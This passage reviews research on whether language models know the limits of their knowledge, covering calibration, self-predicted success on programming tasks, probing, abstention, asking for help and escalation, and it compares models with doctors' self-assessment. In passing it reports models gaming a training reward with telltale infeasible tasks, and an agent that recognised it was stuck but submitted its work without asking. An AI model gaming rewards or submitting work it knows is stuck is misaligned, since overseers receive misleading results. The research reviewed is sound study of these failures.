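OpenAI's report that feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration fits this account, as does a more recent result. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate its confidence on multiple-choice factual questions. With two options, that temperature would turn 99% into about 75%. Yet GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.90, which is very good. The researchers had no version of GPT-4o from before its feedback training, so they couldn't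 tell how much of the overconfidence came from feedback.

This repair is of little use to someone typing into a chat window, because it requires access to the probabilities and a set of similar questions with known answers. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but Kumaran and colleagues also found that the stated confidence was less informative than the probabilities.

### Predicting success at programming

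A wrong answer to a trivia question does very little harm, but a failed attempt at a long task wastes time and may do damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments to test whether models can predict such failures, using Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short programming tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one, after a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. It attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at telling them apart than weaker ones. Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general ability rose,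 and they also seemed to get better at distinguishing the tasks.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model played a contractor who receives nine offers of programming work in a row. It could decline an offer, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether its code had worked, and it could still see all the earlier offers and results when the next offer came. The researchers also instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

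Models differed greatly in how they responded to this experience. GPT-4.1 remained almost as confident at the ninth offer as at the first, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates of success only a little but accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of them, the share that a perfect judge of its own ability would accept, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved, but every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

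The models that improved had mostly become more cautious in general and were only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Caution alone can raise profits considerably. Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks. It accepts 91, succeeds at 49 and fails at 42, so it earns $7. If it ranks the tasks as before but accepts only the 50 it rates itself most likely to complete, it might succeed at 35 and fail at 15, and earn $20.

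Barkan and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with their stated estimates. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its estimate was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. The thresholds showed that all the models were somewhat risk-averse. So the poor decisions came mainly from inflated estimates, and a model with accurate estimates could have decided well using much the same rule. This is also evidence that the stated estimates were meaningful, because they predicted the models' decisions.

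The third experiment used 499 real, multi-step software problems. A model could run up to 70 commands on each problem, and after each command it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly became confident about problems they would solve, but they also slowly gained confidence on problems they would fail. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail at the end of the work than after the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

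The researchers switched off such reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate. They also did not compare the models with human programmers. They cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting which trivia and drawing questions they would get right. So the overconfidence may not be unique to machines.

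The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, but overconfidence has persisted in some later ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

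### What a network represents and what it uses

A model's network might contain information that its output leaves out. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a text. In *probing*, researchers record the activations for many texts and train a simple classifier to predict some fact from them, such as whether the model's answer will be right. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about that fact. But the model may not use that information, just as a doctor may not notice her pulse even if it predicts her mistakes.

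*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) uses probing to test whether models register that a name is unfamiliar. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs but asserts only what she knows. By this standard, someone who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper shouldn't say that he was born in Melbourne, but she can retreat to something vaguer, such as "Australia" or "his home town".

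The researchers replaced real names with invented ones of a similar kind, such as other Australian-sounding names for Peiper. They used Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could check how often a sample of the names appeared in it. A typical real name appeared hundreds of times or more, while a typical invented one appeared at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe told real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The signal was clearest just before the middle layers. But the models were much more likely to complete the sentence with a specific place or company, even when the name was invented and a correct vague completion was available.

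So the information was present but did not affect the output. This is not very surprising, because Pythia models have learned only to predict text, and in most text a specific place follows "was born in". Their training did not reward admitting ignorance. Recognising a name is also only part of knowing a fact, since a person can know who Peiper is without knowing where he was born.

To learn whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this after first testing whether a model's confidence predicts when it declines to answer. In that first study, GPT-4o answered 1,000 questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option for declining to answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted which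 questions it would decline much better than the other predictors they tested, such as how easily a search could find relevant text. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

Declining some questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the 434 questions it was surest about would have given an accuracy above 80%. GPT-4o used its confidence in deciding whether to decline, but used it rather poorly.

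They then experimented on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it was confident and over 25 where it wasn't, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions should make it act more confident, and subtracting it should make it act less confident. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined to answer 7.0% of questions after the addition and 66.5% after the subtraction.

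An intervention like this proves that something in the activations drives abstention, but whether that something is confidence depends on how the researchers chose it. They defined a confident case by how far the model preferred its best answer to the option of declining, so the difference they added may partly push the model away from declining, regardless of any information it has about the facts. Gemma's accuracy supports this suspicion. It got 59.2% of questions right when it answered only about a third of them, and 53.7% when it answered nearly all, so it chose which extra questions to decline only slightly better than chance. A cleaner test would take the difference from the first round, where declining wasn't possible, and see whether it still changed abstention in the second.

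In a final test, the researchers told models to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. Whether the models declined depended on both the threshold and their earlier confidence. Gemma at first hardly responded to the instruction, so the researchers tried 20 other wordings and kept the one that worked best. A confidence signal is a weak safeguard if it affects behaviour only under some wordings.

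### Scoring a claim to know

The simplest way to score self-knowledge is to ask a model whether it knows something and count how often it is right about that. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its 15 tests, called the knowledge boundary. A model answers a very hard exam question, then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve the question. It earns credit for saying yes when its answer was right and no when its answer was wrong. The newest of the 18 models tested were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average across all the tests, 66.1 out of 100, and was the only model to score above 50 on every one, including the knowledge boundary.

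Li and colleagues also tested 36 people. On self-awareness, the group of tests that includes the knowledge boundary, even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 50.6%. But the researchers left out two of the four self-awareness tests because these didn't suit people, and they fixed the human score at 100% on a third, recognising one's own writing. Much of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with knowing what one knows.

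The scoring of the knowledge boundary has a flaw too. A model that gets only 20 of 100 hard questions right can score 80 by always saying that it doesn't know. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a measure that gives no credit for this. Let H be the share of its right answers for which a model claims to know, and F the share of its wrong answers for which it does. The measure is

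d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If a model claims knowledge equally often in both cases, d′ is 0. The researchers treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. They put the factual question and the question "do you know this?" in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't simply defend an answer it had just given.

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims not to know | d′ |
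|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 54% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 51% | 31% | 1.02 |
| Gemma3 4B | 47% | 19% | 46% | 0.04 |
| Gemma3 4B after training | 56% | 53% | 37% | 0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know 84% of the trivia answers it got right, but also about 53% of those it got wrong, for a sensitivity (d′) of 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95. When it claimed not to know an answer, it usually got it right. Gemini 3 Flash's claims were accurate more often, because it got nearly every answer right and nearly always claimed to know, but they did less to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

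### Training the ability

The rows marked "after training" show Park and colleagues' results for small models. Their method makes many copies of a model with slight random changes, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy gets one point for a right answer and another for correctly claiming that it does or doesn't know the answer. The researchers couldn't reward correct claims alone, because a model could then get full marks by deliberately answering every question wrongly and claiming not to know. Before training, the small models could barely predict whether they knew an answer, but afterwards they did so as well as far larger models.

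Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to train self-knowledge without telling the model whether it was right. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. If six of the eight judgements agree, the reward is 0.75, and if all eight agree, it is 1. This rewards consistency, so a model that always makes the same mistake about itself gets the full reward, like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. The models could also earn reward by proposing tasks with telltale words such as "generating images", which a text-only model obviously can't do, and the researchers had to filter these tasks out.

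Kale and Dhami report relative gains of up to 28%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.56% to 42.99% on a test of whether the model was consistent about which tasks were feasible. On an external set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its score rose from 56.12 to 63.10. This is an improvement in recognising questions that nobody could answer, which is different from recognising questions that others could answer but the model can't.

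Park and colleagues have better evidence that training carries over. They trained their models only on English trivia and report improvements on other question sets and in other languages. In one experiment, they taught a model some fictional facts, then trained it to judge whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its judgements about whether it knew the fictional facts improved too, although it had not been trained to make them. It is less clear whether such training would help with Barkan and colleagues' programming problems, because detecting a stored fact is different from predicting that a long task will go wrong.

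### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A language model could do well on most of these tests without any knowledge of itself, because it could have learned from human writing which questions are hard. Similarly, a junior doctor who says she is unsure about a child's X-ray may know that she has read very few of them, or she may only have heard that everyone finds them difficult. Either belief could make her confidence match her accuracy, but only the first is about herself.

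Several of the experiments can't separate a model's knowledge of its own limits from knowledge of what models in general find hard. For their contracts, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model that knew which tasks were hard for models in general would have made perfect decisions. Kumaran and colleagues did control for difficulty, but they measured it by how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 attempts with the options shuffled, which doesn't show whether other models find the question hard. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that four Qwen3 models chose to search for information 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, but either kind of knowledge would explain that difference.

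Questions that only one of two models answers correctly can separate a model's knowledge of its own limits from its sense of which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues used two models of the same size and design but different training text. They trained each to predict its own success at trivia, then picked out the 650 questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right.

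| Average estimate of "I know" | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident about the questions that only it could answer. If the models had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, both should have been more confident about the same group of questions. So they had some knowledge of themselves, but not much, since the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points. A model that judged itself well would show a far larger gap in confidence between questions it certainly got right and questions it certainly got wrong.

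They also trained each model to predict the other's success. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should learn to predict its own success better than another model can. Model B did, with an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 when model A learned to predict B's success. But both models predicted model A's success equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. Moran and Whiting's later comparison of 20 models also suggests that such predictions work mostly because models find the same questions difficult.

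The results with fictional facts in Park and colleagues' experiment suggest otherwise, because human writing contains no estimate of how hard it is to know something that researchers have just made up. The model was probably responding to whether the names seemed familiar. Familiarity is a crude signal, but it depends on what this model has learned, so it provides some information about the model itself. It is a private cue in Hampton's sense, like a monkey's weak memory of a picture.

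The distinction matters when deciding whether a model should abstain. An estimate of general difficulty is good enough where all models and people fail on the same questions, but not where a system has unusual weaknesses. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Children who can spell find this task easy, so a model that judged difficulty by what people find hard would be confident in its answer. A user is also unlikely to check the answer, because the question seems easy.

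### From quiz questions to human affairs

All the measurements of confidence above require correct answers that can be checked, such as where Allan Peiper was born or whether a program passes its tests. Weizenbaum was concerned with tasks such as sentencing a defendant or advising a patient, where people disagree about which answer is right and sometimes about what would make it right. A judge who is 80% sure that a sentence is just can't check whether 80 out of 100 such sentences were just.

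The results do apply to the factual questions within such tasks. Before passing sentence, a judge needs to know what the law allows and what the defendant has done before. A model that could detect gaps in its knowledge of these facts would be useful to her, and the training experiments give some reason to expect models to get better at this. But the experiments are not evidence that such a model would detect when a factual question had turned into a question about what is fair.

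Some questions about human affairs fall in between, because their right answers depend on what a group of people accepts. AwarenessBench includes questions about customs in particular countries, such as whether a guest at a housewarming party may put a gift on a table without unwrapping it. The benchmark tests whether models know these customs, but its questions about the limits of their knowledge come from science and other academic exams. Researchers could easily test both together by checking whether a model's confidence drops for the countries whose customs it gets wrong. That would show whether the model recognizes its ignorance, as the Norwegian engineer does when she asks the family next door what to wear to the funeral, or misses it, as she does when she hands over her gift with the wrong hand. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish between the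 truth and what humans say. The two are nearly the same for customs, but they can differ on questions of justice, where most people may oppose a just sentence for a crime.

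## Experiments on when language models ask for help

A language model that recognises it doesn't know something still has to decide whether to consult another program or a person. To test how well models make this decision, You and colleagues gave them a quiz that stated the price and quality of the available help.

The researchers gave seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 2,291 questions from the sciences and humanities. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0, whether the model or the expert gave it, but consulting carried a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. The researchers tested every model on every question under all 54 combinations of three levels of expert accuracy (60%, 80% and 95%), three fees and six waiting charges.

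To determine when a model should have asked for help, the researchers had it answer the same questions without an expert available. They used the probability of its chosen answer as its confidence, calibrated on other questions. Under the formula for when asking is worthwhile, a model should ask whenever its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the costs. The table assumes an expert who is right 80% of the time and charges no fixed fee.

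| Waiting charge | Score if the expert is right | Average score from asking | Ask when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | never |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.70 | never |

The last row is the decisive test because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the model's confidence. Asking the expert scores −0.5 even when the expert is right, while answering alone scores 0 or 1, so even a blind guess is better than asking. All seven models still asked, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. Six of them asked more often in this condition than when waiting carried no penalty.

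### What the models responded to

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. When waiting was free, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their lowest-confidence tenth and on 0% to 52.0% of those in their highest-confidence tenth. But the expert's accuracy barely affected how often they asked. With free help, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

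The models could read the numbers, since all seven picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time in a separate test, but they had difficulty combining them. Given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price of asking, they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. Irrelevant wording also affected them. Five models asked for help more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points, when the prompt added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, although this changed nothing about the scores.

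The percentages depend a lot on how the researchers set up the quiz. They switched off reasoning and read each decision from the probabilities for the start of the reply, so the models could not do the subtraction step by step. They also left out models that almost always or almost never asked when help was free. In the main experiment, the expert was always option 5. In a further test with different questions and rotated option numbers, Gemma-4-E4B asked on 12.3% of trials where asking was bound to lose, compared with 56.0% in the main experiment. Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3%.

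A wider test covered 46 models from nine developers. At the waiting charge of 1.5 points, 28 of them clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 clearly asked on more than half. The mistake is common but not universal. The 46 included two of OpenAI's newest closed models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the totals don't separate closed models from open ones, so they don't show whether the newest models make the mistake.

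### Training the model or deciding for it

You and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models, training them further on this kind of decision. They measured regret, the average number of points a model lost per question by choosing the worse action. On new questions with similar terms, training cut regret by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points to 0.016–0.041.

But the models' choices became less consistent after training. An expert who is right 80% of the time and charges 0.1 points is worth as much as one who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.2, so a model should treat the two offers alike. When the researchers presented groups of three equivalent offers, the models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of groups before training and 11% to 31% afterwards. A model that ignores the terms altogether is perfectly consistent, so this isn't as bad as it sounds. Still, it suggests the models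 had learned to respond to the charges without learning the exact rule. With waiting charges of 0.4 to 0.7 points, at or above the top of the training range, training reduced regret in two models but increased it in the third.

The researchers also tried taking the decision away from the model. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, and the expert was a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had answered 64% of a practice set correctly. A rule outside the model then chose between the model's stored answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. Because the answers stayed the same, only the choice between them could affect the result. Scores were 0.180 to 0.273 points per question higher with the rule than when the models chose for themselves.

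This rule used the model's stated confidence on each question. When the researchers replaced that confidence with the model's average accuracy on the practice set, the rule did at least as well, with a gain of 0.185 to 0.276 points. The simpler rule makes the same choice for every question under given terms. For example, if a model got 45% of the practice questions right, the rule sends every question to the expert when the penalty for asking is less than 0.19 points, and none when it is more.

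Confidence on each question could still be useful. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the penalty for asking for help was so high or so low that one choice was better however sure the model was. The confidence measure was also weak. The models rated themselves from 0 to 9, and one model's calibrated rating was the same on every question. A better measure could help a lot. The hypothetical scan reader A, which reported its average accuracy on every scan, earned far fewer points than program C did after a user corrected C's scale.

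### Who needs to hold the knowledge

Even so, the result suggests that a system can ask for help fairly sensibly even when the model inside it cannot judge its own accuracy. Somebody marks the model's past answers, and a few lines of code compare its accuracy with the expert's. The knowledge of the model's limits is then in the record of marked answers and the rule for comparing them. People also rely on records like this, as the doctor does when she discounts her confidence about a child's X-ray.

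Other experiments also found that a model's record is more informative than its self-assessment. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time. A much smaller model, trained on the marked answers of eight models, distinguished Llama3-70B's right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

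Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found something similar for behaviour in general, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. When models were given measurements of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A separate model given the same measurements reached 0.28.

A record is only useful if it belongs to the right system. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each of 26 models another model's results and presented these as its own. All 26 changed their predictions about themselves toward the false record, by about 5 points for every 10 points of difference between the false record and the model's real one. So whoever keeps a model's record has to make sure it describes that model, and probably has to start a new record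 when the developer updates the model.

This arrangement fits the formal claim. It needs marked answers, and people wrote the answer key for trivia, but another program could mark tasks such as arithmetic. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence for the constitutive claim, and better evidence that looking inward isn't enough.

### Escalating decisions to a person

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on real events and past human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person. Most prompts included a hint with a success rate, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

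Every model escalated less as the success rate rose, but their thresholds for escalating differed widely. The researchers estimated that GPT-5-mini would escalate half its cases at a success rate of 53%, and GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, at 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was above 100%, which means that it would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts gave no costs. But a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally send its staff far more or far fewer cases.

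The researchers also told two models that acting on a wrong prediction would be four times as bad as escalating. A model should therefore act only when its prediction is more than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without this information and 63.9% with it. Letting the model reason first didn't help by itself, but reasoning and this information together raised the figure to 78.8%. The models that You and colleagues tested might also have done better if they could have reasoned before choosing.

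Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the success rate from the hint and calculated the expected penalty for acting. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on predictions about films, which were not in its training. When the researchers removed the hint, its accuracy fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when the penalty for an error was four times that for escalating. The model made up a success rate, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It had learned to use information about its own reliability but still needed someone to supply that information.

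Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Overall, GPT-5-mini escalated as if its accuracy were 80%, close to the actual 78%. But this implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some online comments.

As a check, the researchers added dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The six models that took this test escalated between 68% and 100% of these cases, with or without a hint. The researchers think the models recognised that these questions have no objectively correct answer, but the models may simply have learned from human feedback to avoid such topics. Either way, they usually left the choice to a person, as Weizenbaum thought they should.

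### Noticing that there is something to ask

The prompts gave these models an explicit option to hand over. In ordinary use, people who give unclear instructions seldom add "or ask me what I mean". In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

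When the researchers asked models whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the researchers just asked the questions, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

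*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people, too, seldom ask for clarification when language is ambiguous. When they do ask, they have often already acted and want to check that they did the right thing, which can be efficient if a mistake is easy to undo. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes training models to ask only when the reply would change the result. For example, if every jacket in a room is medium, a model asked "What size is that jacket?" doesn't need to find out which one the person means.

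Guessing does more damage in a long task. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, adapted 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps or contradictions. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands and use tools, and they could also ask a simulated person questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 38% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 87% to 5%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 12% when it had to ask.

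Most gaps became visible only during the work. When the researchers gave Claude the written database task without tools, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work without asking for help. Junior doctors who hold back from calling for help may do much the same.

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a smaller model, rewarding questions that addressed a real gap and penalizing useless ones. Its questions improved, and it solved more tasks. Training a model only on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is some evidence against the view, which Collins might take, that such training works only for the kinds of cases the trainers thought of. It isn't conclusive, because the same researchers designed the gaps in both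 sets of tasks.

A model can also ask often but about the wrong things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, left facts out of 43 planning tasks and calculated which of those facts would change the best plan. In one task, the best routes depended on the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline but not on the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline. Before submitting a plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly optimal plans when it had every fact, but when it had to ask, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks.

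These agents asked too little or asked about the wrong things, whereas the models tested by You and colleagues asked too much. The most likely explanation is that models' use of help depends heavily on how the task presents it. They overuse help when it is one of five listed options, but underuse it when they have to interrupt their own work to get it. In both cases, their decisions to ask don't track the value of the answer very well.

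### What a points game leaves out

In You and colleagues' quiz, a model asks for help by choosing an option, and the expert replies with a complete answer. The model doesn't have to work out what to ask, which is much of the difficulty in Tang and colleagues' tasks. Real people often give less complete replies than the quiz's expert. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person with the missing facts over 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated person.

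A points game also treats each question separately. A trainee doctor who calls the consultant tonight may learn something that saves her ten calls next year, so the call can be worth making even if it isn't worth the trouble for this patient. The consultant also learns about her, and if her calls are usually well judged, he will probably take the next one more seriously. The models tested by You and colleagues kept nothing from one question to the next, so asking for help that lost them points was simply a mistake, but a trainee might sensibly ask in the same situation because of what she would learn. She also has to make some calls however sure she is, because some decisions belong to the consultant.

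Perhaps the most important thing the experiments omit is that a colleague can volunteer information. A consultant who hears about a patient may ask a question that had never occurred to the doctor, which can make her aware of a gap in a way that a reply to her own question can't. The experiments deliberately prevent this. Elfeki and colleagues' simulated person calls any off-target question irrelevant. Tang and colleagues told their participants to answer only questions about a specific object, because a model could otherwise ask "any other constraints?" and receive every missing fact at once. That restriction is a reasonable way to test whether a model can find the gaps itself, but it rules out the kind of open-ended question that is very useful on a hospital ward.

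## How professionals learn where their competence ends

Medicine is a good place to test the developmental social claim, because trainee doctors have colleagues who can tell them things they haven't thought to ask about. Doctors spend a decade or more among people who teach, examine and correct them. If people learn where their competence ends in this way, doctors should be rather good at judging their own competence.

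Professionals are generally not good at judging their own competence. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, looked for studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or a supervisor's opinion. Of 725 articles, 17 met their criteria, and these contained 20 comparisons. In 13 comparisons, the self-ratings had little or no relation to the outside measure, or an inverse one, and in the other 7 the association was positive. The table gives five of the studies.

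| Participants | What they rated | Outside measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Confidence in giving a knee injection | Injecting a model knee | The more confident did somewhat worse (correlation −0.25) |
| 67 New Zealand general practitioners | Knowledge of 20 medical topics | True-false tests on three topics | Correlations of only 0.19 to 0.21 |
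| 50 Australian general practitioners | Understanding of research terms | Explaining the terms to an interviewer | Explanations rarely matched the ratings and never exceeded them |
| 178 US doctors | Comfort with diagnosing smallpox | Written cases and photographs | The more comfortable did better |
| 48 US doctors | Language and cultural skills | Patients' reports | Doctors with higher self-ratings had more satisfied patients |

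A correlation of 0.2 is very weak. It means the doctors' self-ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in their test scores.

Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. Davis and colleagues count a study of 55 Canadian doctors as positive, but report that the doctors who thought themselves most sensitive to patients' emotions diagnosed less accurately. In four of the seven positive comparisons, the outside measure was other people's opinion of the doctor. In one of these, 22 newly qualified British doctors rated their basic clinical skills much as their supervisors did, but their self-ratings did not correlate significantly with their performance of those skills in a practical exam. Perhaps doctors learn their reputation from colleagues, and that reputation can differ from their ability. The study is too small to establish this, and the ratings varied so little that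 the agreement may only mean nearly everyone chose similar numbers.

Most of the 17 studies were small, several had serious statistical flaws, and none is more recent than 2005. A newer review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), has slightly more favorable findings. It concludes that doctors' self-assessments predict their performance weakly to moderately, and that when doctors misjudge themselves, they are often overconfident. Three American boards that certify doctors paid for the review. They have an interest in the conclusion that doctors need outside assessment, although the researchers had the final say over the text.

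### Noticing a limit in the moment

Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who study medical education, think a general self-rating is the wrong thing to measure. A doctor has to decide whether she can treat a particular patient with what she knows now or should slow down, look something up or call someone, but she rarely has to decide how good she is at cardiology. Eva and Regehr call the general judgement self-assessment and the judgement about the case in hand self-monitoring. Self-monitoring is close to discrimination, the ability to tell cases one will get right from cases one will get wrong.

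Someone can be good at self-monitoring and bad at self-assessment. Suppose two doctors can each tell exactly which cases they would get wrong. One would get 5 cases in 100 wrong, and the other 30. Both monitor themselves perfectly, but if a researcher asks them to rate themselves out of five, both may answer "four" because neither has counted how many cases they would get wrong.

Eva and Regehr (2011), in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, report two studies in which people could answer a question or put it off. As usual, participants' overall self-ratings were a poor guide to their performance. But whether they answered or waited, how long they took to decide and how confident they were in each answer were all strongly related to performance. In an earlier experiment by Eva and Regehr, participants could also choose which subjects to answer questions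 on, and the order they chose matched their accuracy.

Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012), in *Influences on medical students' self‐regulated learning after test completion*, used the same method with 67 medical students. The students first answered only the questions they felt confident about, then gave their best answers to the rest. They got 71% of the first group right and 40% of the second. So they knew something about their limits, but a student who passed every doubtful question to a senior would still have got 29% of the remaining questions wrong. When the students later saw the correct answers, they paid particular attention to questions they had felt sure of but got wrong, and to those they had put off but got right.

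Unlike someone taking a test, who can easily see that a question needs an answer, a surgeon has to notice for herself when a routine operation stops being routine. Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons about such moments for *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010). The surgeons planned before the operation to slow down at some steps they knew were dangerous, and at other times slowed down because something unexpected happened. This is good evidence that experienced people monitor themselves while they work.

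The surgeons also described failures. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, quotes a companion article in which one surgeon, whose team had been chatting during an easy operation, said that "bile duct injuries always happen in easy gall bladders". Moulton and colleagues observed that an error is often the only evidence that a surgeon's attention has drifted. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that the researchers chose surgeons with good reputations, so nobody knows whether less able surgeons slow down at the right moments.

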